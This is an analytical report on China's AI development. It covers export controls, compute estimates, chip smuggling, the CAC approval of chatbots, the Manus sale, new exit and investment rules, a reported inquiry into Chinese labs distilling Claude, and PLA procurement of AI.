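But China has fewer independent competitors than Gul's "dozens". Jernite and colleagues counted 15 Chinese publishers of very large original models, and 01.AI has already stopped competing. The remaining developers also share weaknesses, since most want the same scarce chips and all answer to the same government. Splitting the chips among 15 developers allows more experiments but leaves fewer for the largest training runs, which three American companies can each carry out.

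Gul's argument is strongest against attempts to stop Chinese AI by targeting individual companies. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 despite sanctions, and if the sanctions had prevented the release, developers could have switched to Qwen or Kimi. The argument is weaker as a prediction about who will build the most capable model, because having 15 good models does not produce a better one.

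## Chips and computing power

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese developers have since relied on weaker chips made for the Chinese market, chips rented abroad, smuggled chips, and a growing supply from Chinese companies, above all Huawei.

### From chip design to electricity

An AI chip combines a processor, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor that feed it data. Different organisations control each step, from design to power supply.

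| Step | Who acts in China | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Huawei, Cambricon, units of Alibaba and Baidu | Less powerful designs, reliance on Western design software |
| Manufacture | SMIC, a partly state-owned foundry | No access to the most advanced machines |
| Memory | CXMT and other memory makers | Little HBM production so far |
| Data centres | Cloud companies, telecoms operators, local governments | Mixed chips, weak demand in some places |
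| Electricity | The NDRC and state grid companies | Cheap power is far from most users |

A foundry makes chips that other companies design. The best foundries print circuits with extreme-ultraviolet machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and it can't sell them to China. So China's SMIC has to print the finest layers in several passes on older machines, and each extra pass can spoil a chip. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes SMIC as stuck at the 7-nanometre generation, which its Taiwanese rival TSMC reached in 2018.

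Memory may be an even tighter limit. The United States banned HBM sales to China in December 2024, and CXMT was still building up its own production in 2026. Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an investor's analysis, estimates that the memory shortage limits 2026 output to between 250,000 and 300,000 chips in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C, although SMIC could make more processors.

The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei will produce computing capacity equal to between 62,000 and 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States, counting all chips that American companies design, wherever they are made. Huawei's output would be between 0.9% and 2.3% of the American figure. Wing's memory limit converts to roughly 77,000 to 92,000 B300s, which is within the range that Hudson cites for Huawei.

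CFR tested a much more generous assumption, in which Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power would still fall from 5% to 2% of Nvidia's, because Nvidia is increasing both its output and the computing power of each chip faster.

### What the United States allows

Each tightening of the rules led Nvidia to design a weaker chip for China. ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many of each chip China bought. It converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

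| Period | Nvidia chip sold legally | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 237,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

The first export controls had a large loophole. They limited how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia made the H800, which had slower connections than the H100 but almost the same arithmetic speed. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The later H20 had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, though its fast memory made it good at running trained models.

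In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence even for the H20. It relented in July, but Chinese officials then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The H200 has the same processor design as the H100 but more and better memory, and exceeds the control threshold almost tenfold, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

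Officials have approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), an opinion article. If all the chips were H200s and all of them arrived, they would provide about twice as much computing power as all earlier legal purchases. But approved chips may not be delivered, and Beijing has reasons to keep them out.

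The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and addresses renting. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs the controls, described its purpose as preventing companies from getting round the restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, sets out the main changes:

- An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
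- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand need a licence, with an exception for customers that have American headquarters.
- Chinese chip designers have fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign foundries.

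"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so a data centre could cross the limit by renting out less than half that many chips.

The rule regulates the export of the hardware, not the rental, and depends on what the exporter knows about the data centre's customers. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 that would let the Commerce Department license remote access directly, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

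Companies reacted quickly to the rule. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for some data centres with Chinese tenants.

### Smuggled chips

Large-scale smuggling of chips into China is well established, but the total amount is uncertain. Allen, an analyst who testified to Congress in 2025, cited journalists' interviews with people in eight smuggling networks. There was evidence that each network had made deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines to deceive inspectors.

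Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two estimates and combined them:

1. For diversion, it added up the chips in indictments and news reports, discounted allegations that might be false, and adjusted for undetected smuggling. The median was about 530,000.
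2. For resale, it multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by the likely volume each sold, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median was about 700,000.

The two methods use partly different evidence, so their agreement is encouraging. But the first method depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of diverted chips, and a detection rate of 10% would imply a far higher total than a rate of 80%.

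Most of the known cases of chips being diverted to China are still allegations. They cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 90% of which come from two cases. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at its sites. The missing chips, roughly 50,000, may have gone to China, but nobody has proved this in court. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026, according to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*. By comparison, a plea deal in another case covers 1,776 H100s.

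Trade records provide separate evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Such gaps are common, because China records where a product was made and the exporting country records where it was sent. The servers' prices are stronger evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than ordinary servers, and put the value of this trade at about $11 billion in 2026. But customs data don't show which chips the servers contain, so some of the shipments may have been legal.

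### Rented chips and China's total

Renting American chips abroad was generally legal before the November rule, so companies had less to hide, but cloud providers don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers. ByteDance uses a large cluster that the American company Oracle built in Johor, Malaysia. ChinaTalk estimated the total by adding up known projects like this one and multiplying the sum to allow for undiscovered ones. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, the main American cloud providers account for about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, so the possible supply is very large. American laboratories rent part of it, and the share that Chinese companies rent is unknown.

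ChinaTalk's full estimate has four parts:

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal foreign purchases | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The estimate of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents is about 14% of the 20 million that Epoch AI counted worldwide. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, also came to about 2.8 million.

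Another possible check is a National Data Administration speech, which a reader mentioned in a comment on the article. It puts AI compute in China at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If this refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as Chinese figures for AI compute usually do, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, reasonably close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented chips.

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, while ChinaTalk puts the share at 16%. The figures differ partly because Epoch leaves out rented chips. Estimates of the American lead in compute differ for similar reasons. Freedom Frequency's *America and China* gives a ratio of about seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine to one. Ownership is highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates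 that Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice ChinaTalk's total for China.

### One laboratory against another

National totals don't show how much compute a particular laboratory can use. Parrack assumes that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. The assumed ratio is much lower than the national one because American compute is divided among more large users.

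Comparisons with DeepSeek give far larger ratios, and some put a leading American developer at more than 36 times DeepSeek's compute. Such a ratio is hard to interpret without the developer's name, the date and the chip counts. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips, including 30,000 H20s. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the 50,000 chips equal about 24,500 H100s. The American developer xAI had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch. That is about 27 times the DeepSeek figure, but the two figures are almost a year apart, and DeepSeek has since raised about 150 billion yuan, partly to buy chips. A comparison with ByteDance, which spends much more on data centres, would give a much smaller ratio.

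### Chinese chips and western power

The state has responded with money, pressure on buyers and cheap electricity. The third phase of the Big Fund for chips started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, nearly six times the size of the national AI fund. Officials have told data centres that receive state money to use Chinese chips, and some western provinces cut electricity bills for those that do. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance* describes a division of labour in which Huawei leads on chips and the big technology companies lead on software frameworks. Chan (2026) told Congress that China was pursuing a "full-stack" approach, from chips to applications.

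Electricity is one of China's advantages. The country generates more than twice as much as the United States, and its data centres used about 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, compared with 184 to 231 in America, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. That is about 1.5% of China's generation, compared with 4% to 6% of America's. With electricity this plentiful, Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips and delivers about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip system, but uses roughly four times as much electricity, according to SemiAnalysis. Cheap electricity makes this affordable, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

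"East Data, West Computing" (东数西算) is a 2022 plan to put data centres where power and land are cheap. The NDRC and other agencies approved eight hubs, including Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. The western hubs suit model training, where a few milliseconds of extra delay don't matter, while services that must respond immediately are better placed near the eastern cities. The western centres don't necessarily use Chinese chips. Quartz reported plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen of them, though the plans don't show that the operators obtained the chips.

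Many computing centres have been underused, and Chinese media reported in early 2025 that as much as 80% of new computing capacity was idle. Centres that local governments had built to meet targets often had small clusters of different chips, which can't easily work together on one large model. Some operators had expected to rent out their centres for training, but many smaller companies gave up training their own models. Demand for running models has grown quickly since then, so the idle share is probably lower now. But a laboratory can still be short of compute while a centre in Gansu has spare chips, if those chips don't suit the laboratory's work.

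### The cost of leaving Nvidia

Most AI developers write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. A laboratory that switches from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's must rewrite or replace the low-level programs it has tuned for Nvidia's, check that the new ones give the same numerical results, and get thousands of chips to exchange data without failures. This work takes engineers' time away from new models.

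iFlytek, which American sanctions forced off Nvidia's chips early, shows how large the cost can be. Its chairman, Liu Qingfeng, said in 2025 that Huawei chips had at first been only about 20% as efficient as Nvidia's for training reasoning models, and that joint work with Huawei had raised this to nearly 80%. At 20%, a job needs five times as many chip-hours. Liu has an interest in presenting the switch as a success, but the low starting point is a costly thing to admit.

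DeepSeek had more trouble with Huawei chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged it to train its next model on them, but that after repeated failures it went back to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. Training is harder because all the chips must stay synchronized for weeks, whereas a failure when the model is answering users affects only a few requests.

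Meituan's LongCat 2.0 shows that a company can now train a strong model entirely on Chinese chips, but most companies don't. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Blablová and Rahman's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. AI may also make it easier to switch to Chinese chips, since an early version of Kimi K3 did most of Moonshot's work on low-level chip programs.

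### What scarcity does to research

Most of a laboratory's experiments are small runs that test whether an idea is worth trying in a larger one. With less compute, researchers test fewer ideas, test them on smaller models or wait longer for results. A laboratory that has enough compute for only one large run also takes a greater risk by using an unproven method in it.

Research speed rises more slowly than compute, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute may make research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to the square root of 3.5. By the same rule, nine times the compute would make research three times as fast. The estimate is rough, but it helps explain how Chinese laboratories can stay fairly close with far fewer chips.

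Serving users takes chips that could otherwise be used for research. In November 2026 DeepSeek cut off long conversations for non-paying users, limited their daily use and capped the length of their inputs, as Lim (2026) reported in *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*. American laboratories also attract Chinese researchers partly by offering them more compute, so a shortage of chips can make it harder for China to keep its researchers.

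Scarcity also makes efficiency more valuable. In Osmonbekov's *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (2026), the analyst Brendan Burke attributes Chinese laboratories' cheaper attention methods to the shortage, arguing that American laboratories at first just used more chips. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) gives more credit to open publication, which lets each laboratory build on the others' work. Both explanations could be right, but American companies also save money when attention methods get cheaper, so the controls can't be the only reason for this research.

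### Have the controls slowed China or spurred it?

The controls have very probably slowed Chinese laboratories. Liang Wenfeng said in July 2026 that China trailed the United States by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). Liang was raising money at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the need for chips. Still, companies pay smugglers' markups and rent data centres abroad because they can't buy enough good chips at home. DeepSeek's early success came partly from chips bought legally before the rules tightened, so V3 and R1 are poor evidence that the later controls failed.

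The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to replace foreign chips with domestic ones. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* calls the controls a catalyst for the Chinese chip industry. The state was already funding chipmakers before Huawei launched its first Ascend chips in 2018, so the effort predates the controls, but the controls gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese chips now provide half of the compute inside the country. That share overstates what China can make on its own, because Huawei built many of its earlier chips with processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and can no longer openly buy either.

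Restrictions on chips therefore increase demand for Huawei's products, while restrictions on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many it can make.

Rhodium Group modelled how this could affect the American lead in compute by 2030. Its looser scenario allows Chinese companies to rent computing power through the big American cloud providers. The strict scenario blocks renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

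| American lead in 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese chips | Strong growth in Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chip production grows equally fast under either policy, strict controls increase the American lead. But if strict controls turn weak growth into strong growth, the lead in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and the controls only widen it temporarily, including to twelvefold in 2027. SMIC's difficulties and the memory shortage make weak growth more likely for the next year or two. A Chinese supply of HBM would be the clearest sign that this was changing.

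## Legal control over models, researchers and foreign capital

The Chinese government can keep a chatbot off the market, cancel the sale of an AI company and stop a researcher from leaving the country. It does some of this under published rules and some through private instructions, which outsiders learn about mostly from unnamed sources.

### How a public AI service gets approved

The main rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. If the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm. In practice, officials treat almost every public chatbot as having that capacity. The usual steps are:

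1. The developer tests its own model and training data and writes a security report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office checks the documents, questions the model through test accounts and may ask for changes.
4. The central CAC in Beijing makes its own checks and decides.
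5. The service receives a filing number and appears on a public list.

Applications built on a model already on file usually need only the lighter registration.

A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee explains how developers should test themselves, and a national standard in force since November 2025 builds on it. The document lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. Its main tests include:

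| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to questions covering the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

A chatbot could therefore give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 risk questions and still pass its developer's test, though officials ask their own questions afterwards. The limit on refusals stops developers from blocking all political questions, because the questions a model should answer cover subjects such as China's political system and history.

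The wait of two to five months doesn't always end in approval. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that its model had failed its first review for unclear reasons, so staff asked other companies what to change.

The April 2023 draft did not exempt internal research. Under the final measures, a laboratory can train a model, test it and publish a paper without the CAC's permission. The measures regulate services, and they don't clearly require a review before a developer uploads open weights to a foreign site such as Hugging Face.

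Approval probably delays products more than research, although building filters leaves engineers less time for other work. The number of rules is also growing. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that Wang Changqing of the China Internet Network Information Center counted about 20 new AI regulations since June 2025.

### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users. Its developer, Butterfly Effect, began in 2022 with offices in Beijing and Wuhan and launched Manus in March 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round that spring. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), the company then closed its Chinese offices,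 laid off staff and reincorporated its parent company in Singapore, which allowed it to get around American limits on investment in Chinese AI.

Meta bought Manus on 29 December 2025 for about $2 billion, up from an earlier valuation of $500 million. Chinese authorities began an investigation soon afterwards. In March 2026 they reportedly barred the chief executive from leaving China, according to CISTEC (2026), a Japanese organisation that advises exporters on security controls. Prior (2026) reports in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* that two founders were barred.

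By early May, the NDRC had ordered Meta to undo the purchase. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*). It still obeyed the order, and by June it had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus (Lee, 2026, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*). On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had generated since the day of the sale, and gave them until 23 August to save copies.

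The founders were running the company again by September, though its ownership was unsettled and there was talk of Tencent becoming the largest shareholder, according to China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026). In October Manus raised more than $500 million. It was reopening its Beijing office and hiring heavily, Peng reported.

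The case shows that registering in Singapore doesn't put a company beyond Beijing's reach while its founders can be held in China. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which probably discouraged it from defying Beijing. The travel ban and the order to undo the sale came before the 2026 rules took effect, so officials must have relied on older powers.

### Investment abroad and technology transfer

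The new outbound investment rules, State Council Order 837, officially took effect on 1 July 2026, according to both Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on outbound investment* (2026) and the official questions and answers on the order. The questions and answers add that Premier Li Qiang signed the order on 5 May. China Money Network instead gives the effective date as 1 June, the day the government published the rules.

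Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion* translates the order in full. Three of its articles would matter to a company that tried to repeat what Manus did:

- **Moving abroad.** Article 2 covers companies and individual residents who acquire a foreign business "directly or indirectly", so a founder's holding company in Singapore could count. Detailed rules for individuals are still to come.
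- **Sending staff.** Under Article 13, posting engineers abroad, training people there or giving technical advice from China can count as exporting technology. If the technology is on the restricted list, the company needs permission. If it is on the prohibited list, the company can't do it at all.
- **Selling to a foreign buyer.** Article 15 lets the NDRC, the commerce ministry and other agencies review foreign investments that may affect national security, as well as later sales of the assets.

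Lawyers at Morrison Foerster expect the order to make "offshore washing" much harder (*中国对外投资规则迎来新变化*). They use the term for restructuring a Chinese technology company as a foreign one before it raises money or is sold. In their reading, officials may even review a deal between two foreign entities. Article 15 doesn't say this explicitly, so how far officials will go won't be clear until the first cases.

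An investor who makes a prohibited investment must stop, sell the shares and hand over any illegal gains, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*. An investor who refuses also pays a fine of 5% to 10% of the investment (50 to 100 million yuan on an investment of 1 billion). The manager responsible pays at most 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The forced sale would usually hurt a founder far more than the personal fine.

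The State Council had already put an outbound investment law on its agenda for 2025 when Meta bought Manus at the end of that year, so the sale can't have started the drafting of the order. Some observers think the sale prompted the order, and the case may have influenced the final text, but neither the order nor the official explanation mentions it.

### Leaving the country

State Council Order 841, on exit and entry, took effect on 15 September 2026, as Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) had announced in July. Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other departments to stop citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control, technology-trade "or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article limits bans for some other offences to between six months and three years but sets no time limit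 for technology offences, as the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) shows.

Article 6 requires the authority to give the person a written explanation of the ban and how to challenge it. But officials can skip this if telling the person might affect national security or a criminal investigation, in which case a researcher could first learn of the ban at the border.

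Article 4 of the order requires a breach of some regulation, as well as a possible danger, before officials can stop someone from leaving China. Accounts of the order often exaggerate this power. Prior, for example, describes it as a power to hold people whose expertise threatens industrial and technological security. *841 号令深度解读* (宋 and 管, 2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stresses that the order doesn't introduce a general requirement to get approval before leaving. The exit and entry law of 2012 already gave State Council departments a broad power to stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security. For technology workers, the new order mainly makes that power more explicit.

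The travel approvals reported in the press go well beyond this text. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official permission to travel abroad. The Information reported that DeepSeek had asked some employees to hand in their passports. On 28 September Bloomberg added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg said the requirement was not a complete ban and that it was unclear whether it covered the families of all restricted staff. The Ukrainian site InternetUA reported that, according to two of Bloomberg's sources, officials had already told several specialists about the family rule.

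All of this comes from unnamed sources, and dozens of articles in several languages repeat the same few Bloomberg reports. The reports are still plausible, because China has long restricted travel by university researchers in sensitive fields, nuclear scientists and managers of state-owned enterprises, according to the South Korean site iNews24. Officials would be extending a familiar practice to private companies. The lawyers' reading of Order 841 doesn't contradict Bloomberg, because officials can tell a company which employees need permission without publishing a rule, and few employees would test whether they could legally refuse.

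### The reported inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models, in which it accused seven Chinese developers of sending customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers. Twelve days later, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating whether sensitive user data had reached Anthropic.

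*China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) reports that the CAC summoned all seven developers but soon focused on DeepSeek and Moonshot, questioning staff at both. Neither company had commented publicly, and officials had not decided on any penalty. Stan could not independently verify the report. Later articles repeat The Information's account, so the evidence for the inquiry is still one news report based on unnamed sources.

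The CAC's choice of targets doesn't follow the size of the campaigns. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, about 23 million to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek. Jing Yang, one of the reporters, attributed the CAC's focus to the examples in Anthropic's report. In one example, Moonshot had silently forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If those requests came from ordinary users, Moonshot may have sent personal information abroad without the consent that Chinese privacy law requires.

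The September figure for DeepSeek's requests to Claude is about 80 times the one in Anthropic's February distillation accusation, and DeepSeek made all the requests in the September figure within 14 days in July. The argument that DeepSeek had little access to Claude therefore no longer holds for models it trained after those requests.

American officials treat distillation as theft of American technology, while the CAC is apparently worried about Chinese data leaving the country. A penalty could still discourage distillation, at least where companies use their customers' requests to do it.

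### Informal control

One of the quickest ways for Chinese officials to influence a company is to summon its managers for a 约谈 ("an appointment to talk"). The officials explain their concerns and expect changes, often without issuing a formal decision. In November 2020 financial regulators summoned the leaders of Ant, Alibaba's payments affiliate. The next day the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing, which would have raised more than $34 billion.

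Officials also give companies unpublished guidance. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. The government can easily reverse such guidance if it changes its mind, but companies can't easily appeal against it because it isn't written down.

The Communist Party has a more permanent presence inside companies. Party rules call for a branch in any organisation with at least three Party members, and company law requires firms to accommodate the branch's activities. In a state-owned enterprise, the Party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. A private company's committee has no such legal right, but its secretary may also be a senior manager, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell the Party's influence from ordinary management.

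Small state shareholdings can carry special rights, such as the board seat that came with the 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. In 2023 a fund linked to the CAC bought 1% of an Alibaba media subsidiary in Guangzhou. Both subsidiaries deal with news, video or other online content, so these stakes are much stronger evidence of state control over what the public sees than of control over model research.

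### Effects on research

Most of the evidence about the effects of these controls comes from single cases and opinions:

| Possible effect | Evidence so far | Measured? |
|---|---|---|
| Public services launch later | Two to five months from filing to listing | Yes, roughly |
| Companies stay Chinese | Manus returned to its founders and reopened in Beijing | One case |
| Secrets stay in China | None published | No |
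| Leading researchers stay | Existing studies predate the 2026 travel limits | No |
| Fewer people return from abroad | Predictions by economists and lawyers | No |
| Less foreign collaboration | Predictions | No |
| Less foreign investment | Reports of new limits, but American rules also restrict it | Not separately |

Travel controls protect knowledge that a company hasn't published, such as how it prepares training data or what it plans to build next, but not what DeepSeek and Moonshot have already published. They are therefore probably more useful at a company that keeps its main models closed, such as ByteDance, and when applied to chip engineers, whose skills are harder to learn from a paper.

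The damage from these restrictions depends on how people react before they become important enough for officials to restrict them. Bloomberg warned that ambitious specialists may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Specialists already working in California face a similar choice, because if they return they could need permission for every later trip, and their children might too. Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told the German broadcaster DW that limits on skilled workers would do more damage than limits on money, since companies can't easily replace an engineer who can't travel. Her argument is reasonable, but she didn't estimate how many people the limits affect. Prior also cites an estimate that about $1 trillion left China in a year. That figure covers all kinds of wealth and the year before the new rules, so it can't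 be used to measure their effect on AI.

Foreign money is a smaller loss for the largest laboratories. American rules had already kept many American investors away from Chinese AI, and DeepSeek's funding came from within China. Bloomberg reported that Beijing has also moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology. Small start-ups have more to lose, because their founders and early investors often hope to sell to a bigger company, and the Manus order removes some of the richest buyers. A founder who wants to keep that option may set up abroad before hiring anyone in China, in which case Beijing would have no company to order back.

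## Research for the military and the police

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), get AI from state-owned arms groups, universities and a growing number of small companies. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, works with some of the same suppliers. Much of the work is secret, so outsiders rely mainly on public tenders and research papers.

### Military-civil fusion

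Chinese leaders have tried to connect the civilian and military economies since 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms factories to make civilian goods as well. Under military-civil fusion, which Hu Jintao introduced in 2007 and Xi Jinping expanded, civilians also help the military. The policy is also meant to create competition for the state-owned arms groups, which long sold to the PLA with few rivals.

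Officials now use the term "military-civil fusion" less in public. *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development* (Cheung, 2025) describes a broader successor, "national strategic integration", which joins the most important parts of the economic, technological, military and security systems. The fall in mentions is therefore poor evidence that Beijing has given up on military-civil fusion.

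### How the PLA buys AI

A public purchase usually goes through these steps:

1. A military unit publishes a request that describes what it wants. Deadlines are often only three to six months after the contract is signed.
2. Companies, institutes and universities bid. Many requests accept only bidders that have operated for at least three years, which shuts out the newest start-ups.
3. The unit publishes an award notice with the project's title, the winner and up to three of the bidders. About three-quarters of notices give the price.

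Titles often begin with 某 ("a certain"), as in "a certain decision-support system", which hides what the system is for. If the unit considers only one supplier, it publishes a sole-source announcement instead.

A small public contract can be worth more to a company than its price, because it may lead to contracts that the PLA offers by invitation and because registered military suppliers can get subsidies.

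Universities and companies can also enter military research through competitions. CSET reviewed 14 that the PLA announced in 2023 and 2024, most involving drones or algorithms. The air force's first "Tianxing Cup", in which programs fought simulated one-on-one air battles, attracted 306 teams from universities, institutes and companies. The organisers of a later contest for unmanned vehicles promised that the best equipment would get priority in fast-track procurement.

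### Who wins the contracts

In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) analysed 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, used a language model to check the results and reviewed disagreements by hand. Their definition of "AI-related" excludes medical systems but is otherwise broad. It includes data processing and hardware that may run AI, so some of the contracts may be for fairly ordinary computing.

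In all, 1,560 organisations won at least one contract. The CSET researchers looked closely at the 338 that won two or more, after counting subsidiaries' contracts towards their parent organisations. Nearly three-quarters of these were nontraditional vendors, meaning suppliers that report no state ownership.

| Type of organisation | Number | Contracts | Known value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
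| State-owned enterprises | 40 | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

(The first two figures for state-owned enterprises are calculated from CSET's other numbers.)

Nontraditional vendors won almost half of these contracts but only about a quarter of the known contract value. State-owned enterprises won about a quarter of the contracts and 63% of that value, more than half of it through their own research institutes. A count of contracts gives a $5.1 million data system, which one of these institutes won, the same weight as a small software job. Totals by value leave out every notice without a price, which excludes 36% of universities' and institutes' contracts but only about a fifth of the others.

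Eleven of the top 15 suppliers were traditional vendors, either state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences won 92 contracts and China Electronics Technology Group (CETC), which makes radars and military electronics, won 90. The most successful nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

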